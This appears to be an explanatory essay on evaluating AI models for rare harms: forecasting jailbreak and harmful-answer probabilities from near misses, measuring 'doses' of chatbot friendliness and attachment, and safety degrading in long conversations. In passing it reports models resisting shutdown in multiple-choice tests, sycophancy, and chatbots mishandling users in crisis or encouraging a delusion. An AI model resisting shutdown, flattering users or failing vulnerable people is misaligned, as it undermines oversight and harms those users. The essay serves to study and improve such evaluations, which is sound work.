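The rule of three treats every clean conversation alike, although some may have come much closer to failure than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses those near misses to forecast what will happen over many more queries. It estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, a jailbreak that fails in a single test might succeed once in 10,000 attempts.

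The researchers convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out very small probabilities. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(share of queries above the score) = a × score + b

The method relies on *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values from a large sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which the line stays straight at the extreme end, so they can extend it to rarer queries.

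Suppose evaluators test 1,000 queries. The tenth most dangerous has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent halves from −8 to −4 as the queries become ten times rarer. A straight line on this method's scale means that the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase in rarity.

| Query | Chance of a harmful answer | Basis |
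|---|---|---|
| Most dangerous 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| Most dangerous 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| Most dangerous 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| Most dangerous 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

Evaluators who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But according to the forecast, 100,000 similar queries would probably include one with about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer.

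Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes much less compute than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

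The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involved chances too small to matter, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

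In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a key ingredient or step. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The method also worked in tests of misaligned choices, such as whether a model would resist being shut down, but these tests used artificial multiple-choice questions.

Jones and colleagues can also combine the chances of all n queries:

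1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the formula for one user's risk, but with a different p for each query. The total chance of a harmful answer can be high even when each query is unlikely to produce one.

The forecast assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Attackers may change their methods, and users may find new applications, so queries from launch week may not represent those a year later. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes. They forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, while popular models receive billions of queries a day.

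### Where the forecast fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast based on 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for 2,050 others.

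One possible cause is a curved tail, in which the chance of failure rises faster than the straight line predicts. Another is a rare kind of prompt. In one experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were unusually strong attacks. A set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one. The 44 ordinary prompts may carry almost no information about the attacks. If so, no method of fitting the line to them would improve the prediction.

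Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the models so that their worst failures fell closer to the line. In their two main experiments, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they have not shown that the approach works on the most capable models or on kinds of attack that were not used in training.

Angell and colleagues matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They made a copy of a model less safe, sampled the copy's answers, and corrected for how much likelier it was than the original to give each one. This requires access to the model's internals. They then used the estimates to forecast risk on unseen requests, with good results. But they forecast from 30% of their reworded requests to the other 70%, so the forecast covered only a little more than twice as many requests as the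 test. Rewordings of the same request could also appear in both sets.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also suggests using its direct probability estimates as inputs to the method of Jones and colleagues. Even a precise estimate applies only to the kind of prompts used to produce it. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues generate prompts with a fixed mathematical procedure and warn against reading the resulting probabilities as rates in actual use. Deployment simulation starts from real conversations but works less well for failures this rare.

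### Counting people in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental distress. The shares in the table come from that publication. The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, the figure Zeff (2025) reported for TechCrunch in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

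| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and the 0.05% of messages also includes suicidal thoughts and less explicit signs.

Because these shares are so small, a large test of ordinary messages can miss a serious problem. Among 10,000 random messages, only about one would show signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the model answered it well, the model's failure rate on such messages could still be as high as 95%, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three. OpenAI therefore also uses sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each subject.

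An automated grader judged 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies acceptable on the set about suicide and self-harm. Like many of OpenAI's safety tests, this set consists of conversations that were likely to go wrong, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not show how many people a week receive a bad reply. OpenAI also reported that bad replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm had fallen by about 65%, but it did not report how common they were before or after.

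The number of people is uncertain too, because false alarms can outnumber true cases when a condition is rare. *The First Positive* gives a medical example in which a condition affects one person in 250,000 and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 13,000, so about 95% of positive results are wrong. OpenAI acknowledges the same problem. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would flag 400,000 people a week who had no symptoms, and it would still miss some people with symptoms.

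The weekly figures don't give a yearly total either. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share of users is 0.15%. If they are different people each week, it approaches 8%. The message counts suggest that, within a week, the signs are somewhat concentrated in particular users. OpenAI didn't say how many messages an average user sends, but suppose it is 20 a week. If signs of psychosis or mania occurred independently across messages, about 0.2% of users would show them each week, nearly three times OpenAI's estimate. To match that estimate, the users who show signs would have to send about three such messages each.

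These estimates describe users' states but can't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened them. Many people would have been in distress without it, and some may have turned to it for help. The count for that week could still have been 1.2 million even if all of those users had been suicidal before opening ChatGPT and its replies had helped them. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare similar people who use it differently, or follow the same people over time.

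## What counts as a dose, and whether more does more harm

To compare people who use a chatbot differently, researchers need to measure how much of it each person gets. Time alone may be a poor measure, because an hour spent checking a tax return and an hour spent talking about a divorce may have very different effects. Dose also matters in stress tests. Evaluators often push a model to extremes, assuming that whatever is harmless at a high dose will be harmless at a lower one, which is true only if harm rises with the dose.

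### Three ways to define the dose

The *intensity of a behaviour* is how strongly a model does something that might cause harm, such as flattering users or acting like a friend. Researchers can measure the share of replies that show the behaviour, or have people or another model score each reply. Like the concentration of a gas, intensity does not depend on how long someone is exposed.

The *amount of use* is how long or how often someone uses the model, in minutes, messages or sessions. It is the easiest of the three to record, but a single figure doesn't show how the use was spread over time. A total of ten hours could be twenty minutes a day for a month or one long weekend. An average of half an hour a day could describe someone who started three years ago or someone who started last week.

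*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who stopped using AI became less lonely compared with a control group. The effect did not detectably vary with how much time they usually spent with AI each day (p = 0.965), but it was larger for people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.021). The paper suggests this may be because AI becomes part of people's routines over time. However, people chose when to open an account, so early users may differ from later ones in other ways. Participants also estimated their own daily time, and errors in those estimates would make a real link between daily time and the effect harder to detect.

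*Susceptibility-adjusted exposure* also allows for how strongly a particular person reacts. A simple version is

adjusted exposure = intensity × amount of use × susceptibility

If two people spend 30 minutes a day with the same friendly model and one reacts twice as strongly, her adjusted exposure is twice as high. Toxicologists make a similar adjustment when they divide a dose by body weight. Multiplying time by intensity assumes that doubling either one has the same effect, as Haber's rule does for gases.

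Susceptibility is hard to measure in advance, but a measure that identifies people only after the model has harmed them can't predict harm. One possible measure is how much people want more social connection, which researchers can ask about on the first day. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. But people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their dealings with other people. The lack of an overall effect is less informative, because a trial with about 90 people in each group would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations.

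### Two users with an hour a day each

Suppose Marta and Owen each use the same chatbot for an hour a day. Marta, a translator, uses it to check the wording of contracts, and Owen, whose wife died last spring, talks to it about his day. A researcher wants to know whether either will become lonelier.

By amount of use, they receive the same dose. If the chatbot affects Owen's loneliness and not Marta's, hours alone can't explain the difference.

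Intensity separates Owen from Marta only if the researcher measures it in the replies each of them gets. A test before release would score the model's general tendency to be warm, which is the same for both. But the model probably answers Owen's messages with sympathy and Marta's with a list of legal terms, so scoring those replies would show that Owen receives far more warmth per hour.

If Owen is lonelier than Marta, adjusting for susceptibility gives him a higher dose. If they are equally lonely, their adjusted doses are the same unless the researcher also accounts for what they talk about. For a different harm, Marta's dose could be higher, because she may be losing skills she needs for her job, while Owen is not practising any such skill. A dose therefore has to be defined for a particular harm. For Owen's loneliness, it might be minutes of personal conversation with a model of known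 warmth.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in a large trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model about either personal and emotional matters or British policy for five to ten minutes every weekday. Each week, participants rated their agreement with statements about relying on the model, such as wishing they could discuss problems with it between sessions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the emotional group scored 7 points higher than the policy group after one week and 10 points higher after four. Because subjects were assigned at random and both groups talked for roughly the same time, the difference must come largely from what people talked about.

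Surveys show a similar pattern but are harder to interpret. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Chatbots and Addiction* describes a study in which people who were dependent on chatbots reported more depression and anxiety. Those who mainly used chatbots to find information reported better psychological outcomes. Using chatbots for information may have protected them, or people who feel well may have less reason to ask a chatbot for comfort.

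### Linear, threshold and non-monotonic curves

A *dose-response curve* relates the size of a dose to the size or frequency of its effect. On a *linear* curve, half the dose does half the harm, and no dose above zero is completely safe. Regulators usually assume a linear curve for radiation and for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging genes. On a *threshold* curve, a dose does no harm until it exceeds what the body can cope with.

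A *non-monotonic* curve changes direction, as the curve for radiation and leukaemia can at high doses. A moderate dose to the bone marrow can turn some blood-forming cells cancerous, while a very high dose kills many of those cells before they can become cancerous. The risk of leukaemia may therefore fall as the dose rises, though the patient is no safer overall.

In the invented example below, researchers test only a dose of 100 and find that it harms 10% of people. All three curves fit that result.

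| Shape of curve | Harmed at 100 (tested) | Harmed at 50 | Harmed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Threshold at 20, then linear | 10% | 3.75% | 0% |
| Non-monotonic, with a peak at 50 | 10% | 20% | 6% |

If people normally receive a dose of 10, the test at 100 would cause needless alarm on the second curve. On the third, it would greatly underestimate the harm to anyone who receives 50. Finding no harm at 100 would be reassuring about lower doses on the first two curves, but not on the third.

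With AI models, a larger dose could plausibly do less harm than a smaller one, because people react to what they notice, as they did to the extreme flattery of OpenAI's April 2025 update. A user who dismisses a model that calls every idea brilliant may still believe one that calls a bad business plan "promising, with a few details to sort out".

### Saccharin and the male rat

A test at a very high dose can suggest a danger that doesn't apply to ordinary use, as happened with the artificial sweetener saccharin. In the 1970s, researchers fed it to two generations of rats, often as 5% of their food, and found more bladder cancer in the second generation, especially among males. A rat eats about a twentieth of its body weight a day, so a rat on the 5% diet ate about 2.5 grams of saccharin per kilogram of body weight daily. A 70 kg person would have to eat about 175 grams a day to match that.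 In 1981, the US government listed saccharin as a substance it expected to cause cancer in people.

Later work explained how the tumours might arise. *Saccharin mechanistic data and risk assessment* (Whysner and Williams, 1996) reports that sodium saccharin consistently causes bladder tumours only in male rats exposed for life, starting at birth. Most tests find that it does not damage genes. One theory is that a high dose combines with protein in the rat's salty, alkaline urine to form tiny crystals. The crystals injure the lining of the bladder, and the cells multiply to repair it, which gives cancer more chances to develop. The paper also cites evidence that the injury and extra cell growth have a threshold dose, below which they would not begin.

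OEHHA, California's office for assessing environmental health hazards, reports that the International Agency for Research on Cancer decided in 1999 that the rat tumours arose through a process that does not apply to people, because human urine is too different. The US government removed saccharin from its list of carcinogens the following year. In the Los Angeles Times article *Saccharin Deleted From U.S. List of Carcinogens*, Kenneth Olden, who directed the institute responsible for the list, defended the original listing as prudent at the time. He added that people had used saccharin for decades without an increase in cancer rates, although national rates could easily hide a small effect.

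Some scientists disagreed. In 1997, an advisory board had voted 4–3 against delisting saccharin. Michael Jacobson, who spoke at that meeting, argued in the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Saccharin Should Not Have Been Delisted* that animal studies had also found cancer in other organs, and that the best study in people had found a link with bladder cancer.

If the crystal theory is right, the experiments gave a correct result for rats on 5% saccharin, and applying it to people on a few milligrams per kilogram was the mistake. To correct it, researchers needed to test lower doses and explain how the tumours formed, because testing more rats at the same dose would not have revealed the error.

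An extreme test of an AI model can mislead in the same way. Suppose an evaluator has a simulated user demand affection in every message until the model declares its love. If the model does this only under constant pressure, the result is little help in predicting how it will treat people who mention a bad day at work. But if it does the same with ordinary users, only more slowly, the test has revealed a real problem early. The evaluator can tell which is true by repeating the test with less pressure, or by finding out why the model behaves as it does.

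### Five strengths of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues, who worked mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, directly measured a dose-response curve for an AI behaviour. They varied how strongly a model tried to form a relationship with its user. The model was cold and formal at low strength, while at high strength it joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and gradually told the user more about itself.

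Kirk and colleagues controlled the strength with a *steering vector*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it produces a reply. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add at one stage to push the replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues built theirs from about 16,000 pairs of example answers, each pairing a relationship-seeking answer with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking answers more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding answers more likely.

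They could then multiply the vector by any number before adding it. The trial used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, with multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model ran unchanged. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of the model's relationship-seeking rose steadily with the multiplier, while its answers stayed about equally coherent.

Written instructions would have been easier than steering the model, but participants might have undone them by asking the model to behave differently. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, models with only written instructions moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25.

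The vector changed the model's sycophancy as well as its friendliness. Sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Some of the apparent effect of friendliness may therefore be due to sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that over three weeks with a sycophantic model, people became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

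In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up for conversations every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 finished. About 400 people used each setting. Another 1,506 people joined a study with a single session and a follow-up survey about a month later. In both studies, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the setting, the subject of conversation, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. They did not randomly assign people to one study or the other, although both groups came from the same pool of volunteers.

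Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes, spread over four weeks, add up to only 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes of exposure, plus some shorter weekly tasks. Some people talk to a chatbot for that long in one evening.

### How liking and attachment changed

After each conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first session, the friendly settings (0.5 and 1) scored 11 points higher than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of the friendly models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between the friendly and cold models.

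Attachment, by contrast, grew over time. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues call *separation distress*. Users of the friendly models scored 6 points higher on average. Scores rose by 1.9 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster with the friendly models, so the gap between friendly and cold models widened by a little under 1 point a week.

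Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good. The question was about a break until Monday in the first three weeks, but about a permanent end in the fourth. The jump may reflect an attachment that had been growing unnoticed, or people may simply find a permanent goodbye sadder than a weekend apart. Participants reported feeling less connected to the model and less understood by it over the month, and this decline was faster with the friendly models. Kirk and colleagues interpret the whole pattern as a split between "liking" and "wanting", which researchers have also described in addiction.

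At the end, participants could say goodbye to the model, which took extra unpaid time, or leave at once. After a month, 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies a rate of about 28% in the single-session study. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so something other than the extra conversations may have caused the difference.

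People were most attached to the model and most engaged at the moderate setting of 0.5, where they were also most likely to see it as a friend and to want AI companionship in the future. At the full strength of 1, people liked the model less and became less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a machine that shows too much emotion or claims a life of its own puts people off.

The peak could lie anywhere around 0.5, since the nearest other settings were 0 and 1. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 AI models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was increasing. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of 0.28, which they describe as closest to the dose with the greatest effect. But 0.28 is almost midway between 0 and 0.5, so this is weak evidence that current models are near the peak.

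### What appeared only after repeated use

Participants rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues also asked them whether AI is actually conscious, or has feelings and self-awareness. The table gives the difference in their answers, in points out of 100, between people who had used the friendly models and those who had used the cold ones.

| Outcome | One session, asked about a month later | Four weeks of conversations |
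|---|---|---|
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 1.3 (not significant) | 5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious or has feelings | 0.9 (not significant) | 4.9 |

Each study randomly assigned people to a friendly or a cold model, so the 5.8-point difference is good evidence that a month with a friendly model raised people's intentions compared with a month with a cold one. The evidence that repetition was necessary is less direct, because people in the single-session study had a month to forget the model. Their intentions could have changed on the day and then changed back. Even if that happened, a lasting change would have required more than one session.

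Other effects appeared sooner. Users of the friendly models rated the model 14 points closer to a friend than a tool, and that difference showed no clear change after the first week, so a one-week trial would have found it.

### No measurable effect on health

Participants answered standard questions about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and contact with other people before and after the month. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. Friendly and cold models had no distinguishable effect on either score. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10).

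These intervals are narrow. A change of 0.05 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The trial therefore rules out all but a very small average effect for conversations of this length over four weeks. It could still have missed serious harm to a few people, or an effect that takes longer to develop.

People who discussed emotional matters finished with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed policy. Compared with participants in the single-session study, the emotional group was about the same and the policy group slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more beneficial rather than done direct harm, but this again relies on comparing two groups that were not formed at random.

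Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person changed. They classified people as showing signs of dependency if their liking for the model fell over the month while their sadness at the end of the week rose. This applied to 23% of participants. One more person fit the profile for every 23 who used a friendly model instead of a cold one. The published figures imply rates of about 25% for friendly models and 21% for cold ones. The difference was one extra person in 11 between people who discussed emotional matters with a friendly model and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

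The profile depends only on the direction of two trends, so a person whose liking fell by one point and whose sadness rose by one point would count. It is not a diagnosis, and it does not require that anyone neglected their friends, lost sleep or tried to stop and failed. Sadness also rose on average at every setting, especially in the final week, so more people fit the profile. The difference between friendly and cold models is therefore more informative than the 23%, though the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.025 in a test that looked only for an increase).

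The 21-day trial with word games is another reason for caution. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion. People may come to want almost any pleasant daily activity, so a measure of chatbot dependency needs to show more than that.

### What a simpler test would have concluded

In this trial, turning the model's friendliness down from 1 to 0.5 increased people's attachment to it. A company that tested only the strongest setting, assuming it was the worst case, would have underestimated the attachment caused by a milder version. It might then have released the milder version believing it had allowed a margin of safety, as it could with a chemical whose effect keeps rising with the dose.

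A company that tested all five settings in one session would have found the 11-point advantage in engagement without learning that most of it disappears, and it would have seen no lasting change in people's intentions. Developers often train models on people's preferences in single conversations, so they may be choosing friendliness when it is most appealing.

This is a single trial of one behaviour in a fairly old model, and other behaviours may have simpler curves. For instance, the more often a model gives wrong information about medicines, the more harm it will probably do, although users may stop trusting a model that is nearly always wrong. Evaluators don't know the curve's shape in advance, so they need to test at least one or two moderate settings as well as the extreme one.

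### When users choose their own dose

The trial by Kirk and colleagues kept the amount of use roughly constant and varied the intensity. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI let the amount of use vary. They followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. They asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day but allowed longer use.

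People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, spent less time with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it. Because nobody assigned the hours of use, this result doesn't establish a dose-response relationship. It has at least three possible explanations: heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may use the chatbot more, or something else may cause both.

Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start solves only part of the problem, because events during the study can also make them lonelier. Suppose a woman's relationship ends in the second week. She talks to the chatbot every night and is much lonelier in the fourth week than in the first. Heavy use would appear to have made her lonelier, even if the conversations helped her. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with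 people. That pattern could appear because chatbots displace friends or because people turn to chatbots after losing friends.

The MIT–OpenAI trial avoids this problem for voice and type of conversation, which it assigned to participants at random. The random assignment supports conclusions about the effects of those two features, but not about the effect of minutes of use.

To measure how time spent with a chatbot affects people, researchers would have to assign that time, for example by asking one group to use a chatbot for 5 minutes a day, another for 20 and a third for 60. Neither of the two large trials did this. Few ethics committees would let researchers assign lonely people to several hours a day for a year, but asking heavy users to cut down is easier to justify. The experiment in which people stopped using AI compared only two doses, normal use and none. Its finding that people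 became less lonely is compatible with the null result from Kirk and colleagues, because the two trials tested different changes. The first removed all the AI that people were already using, sometimes after years, while the second changed the tone of a new chatbot that participants used for a few minutes a day. Adding groups that cut their use by a quarter or a half would begin to show how the effect varies between normal use and none.

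## Long conversations and long-running tasks

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the model's settings stayed fixed for four weeks while its users changed. But a model's behaviour can also change as a conversation or task gets longer. A test that stops after ten messages may therefore predict poorly how the model behaves by the two-hundredth, even if evaluators repeat the test many times.

### Why length can matter

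A chatbot normally doesn't learn during a conversation, because its weights stay the same. It writes each reply from its *context*, which consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any notes saved from earlier chats. If the model behaves differently after 200 messages, the cause is usually something in that context.

Early mistakes can persist because the model's replies become part of the context. Suppose a man asks for help with a visa, and the model wrongly assumes that he is a student. It may build its next ten answers on that assumption, even after he mentions his job.

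Instructions can lose influence as other text accumulates. A developer's 500 words of instructions make up half of a 1,000-word context but 1% of a 50,000-word one. That share doesn't determine how closely a model follows its instructions, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. After OpenAI trained a model to remember them, it stayed aligned for longer.

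The model also adapts to its user. If a woman writes for weeks that her neighbours are spying on her, the context fills with that belief, and the model becomes more likely to go along with it. A memory feature can carry the belief into new chats. Adaptation can also help her. If the model has a record that she recently stopped taking her medication, it has more reason to treat a strange remark as a warning.

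Finally, a longer conversation contains more replies that could go wrong. As with the number of uses, the risk adds up even if the model never gets worse. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, about 40% of conversations with 50 replies would contain at least one harmful reply.

If the chance of harm per reply is constant, evaluators can measure it in short conversations and calculate the risk in long ones. If the chance rises as the context grows, they need to test long conversations.

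### The same task in one message or several

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split the instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem into pieces, which a simulated user gave to the model one at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the full instruction at once.

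The models did worse mainly because they received the instructions in pieces over several messages. They often guessed the missing details, produced a full answer too early and then relied on it after the user had supplied more information. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did about 95% as well as with the original wording.

The researchers also ran each task several times. The models' better runs were only about 15% worse than their better runs with full instructions, but the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled. An evaluator who ran each conversation only once could therefore overestimate or underestimate a model's performance.

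In a further experiment on two models, splitting the instruction into just two pieces caused a large drop in performance. A two-message test would have found this weakness, so the result is not evidence that evaluators need very long conversations. The tasks measured skill, so the 39% figure is not an estimate of how much safety declines. The models also date from early 2025 or before.

Longer conversations do not always make models easier to misuse. When Cisco tested 15 models, three resisted misuse better in multi-message tests than in single-message tests, and the two kinds of test ranked the models differently, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

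### Conversations with people in crisis

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of ChatGPT's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safeguards after many messages. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, but OpenAI did not say how many messages it takes or how often it happens.

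*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* describes a lawsuit over the death of a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did. If that is right, much of the talk about suicide came from the model. We would need to compare early replies with late ones to find out whether its replies became worse, because the total can't show this.

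In November 2025, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab published an assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Claude. Experts used teenage test accounts to send thousands of messages that suggested mental distress. The chatbots did fairly well in brief exchanges that mentioned suicide or self-harm openly, but their performance fell "dramatically" in longer conversations, Futurism reported.

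The longer conversations also contained subtler signs of illness. In one, a tester played Lakeesha, a girl showing symptoms of a worsening psychotic disorder. She told Gemini that she had made a crystal ball that let her predict the future, and Gemini responded enthusiastically. Her earlier messages might have led to this response, or Gemini might have replied the same way without them. Testers could find out by sending the same remark in a new chat. If Gemini gave the same reply, a short test with subtler messages would be enough to reveal the problem.

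Meta objected that the assessment took place before it introduced important safety updates. OpenAI had also updated its default model the month before, and it claimed the new version was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder.

The meaning of that figure depends on whether OpenAI counted whole conversations or individual replies. If 95% of conversations are acceptable, one in 20 contains at least one bad reply. If 95% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, about 92% of conversations with 50 replies contain at least one bad one.

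OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries", which give the model important safety information from earlier context. In OpenAI's own tests, they raised GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of possible harm to others. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained mistakes, which the model could then repeat.

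### Scoring a whole conversation

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends testing how a model behaves over a conversation, because a user can escalate gradually. The company warned that a model that handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation can reveal that the user is looking for vulnerable people to target. A grader who saw the replies one at a time could miss this.

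Anthropic therefore recommends having a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. Evaluators should also count unnecessary refusals, since a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. When a user is in crisis, Anthropic treats a refusal that offers no help as a failure.

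It is sensible to fail a model for any bad reply if one such reply could seriously harm someone. But under this rule, longer conversations fail more often even if the model never gets worse. To tell whether it does get worse, evaluators need to compare early and late replies among conversations that have not yet failed.

Suppose they run 1,000 conversations of 50 replies each, and every reply has a 1% chance of failure:

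| Replies | Conversations with no earlier failure | First failures | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% |
| 41–50 | 669 | 64 | 9.6% |

The equal shares in the last column show that the model is no worse late in the conversation. If 130 of the 669 conversations failed in the last ten replies, the share would be 19%, which would be evidence that length itself increases the risk. (It might be an underestimate, because the conversations most likely to fail would tend to drop out early.)

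This calculation requires realistic users as well as long conversations. A simulated user who never changes the subject or takes offence may steer the conversation in a direction no real person would. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, results from simulated patients poorly predicted how real people did on individual cases. Extending such a simulation to 200 messages could increase the error, since each unrealistic message affects what follows.

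### Tasks that run for hours or days

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that limited internal use of a model designed for long-running tasks had revealed failures that its tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, added tests and safeguards, and later restored limited access.

OpenAI now argues that test tasks should be about as long as those in real use, and that monitors should judge the whole series of actions, because steps that look acceptable separately can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. But an evaluator with three days of access to a model can run a day-long task only three times in sequence. Running many copies in parallel allows more attempts, but the evaluator still can't see what one copy would do in its second week.

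OpenAI also found that doing better on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in later use. Evaluators need this kind of evidence to show that a test predicts later behaviour, but the company published no figures with the claim. It had also changed the model's training and added monitoring, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement the tests predicted.

### Parental alerts on new and old accounts

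In the examples so far, short tests make a model look safer than it is, but they can also make a safeguard look worse than it is.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, a set of protections and settings for users aged 13 to 17 that can notify parents when a conversation suggests serious danger. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute sent the product more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and that no parent account received an alert.

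The sessions lasted up to an hour. In its wider testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with longer histories, according to Indiana Public Media's *ChatGPT for Teens rated unacceptable risk* (2026). The institute suggests that alerts depend more on weeks of sensitive conversations than on the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, an evaluator who used only new accounts would conclude that the alerts never work, although they sometimes reach parents of long-term users.

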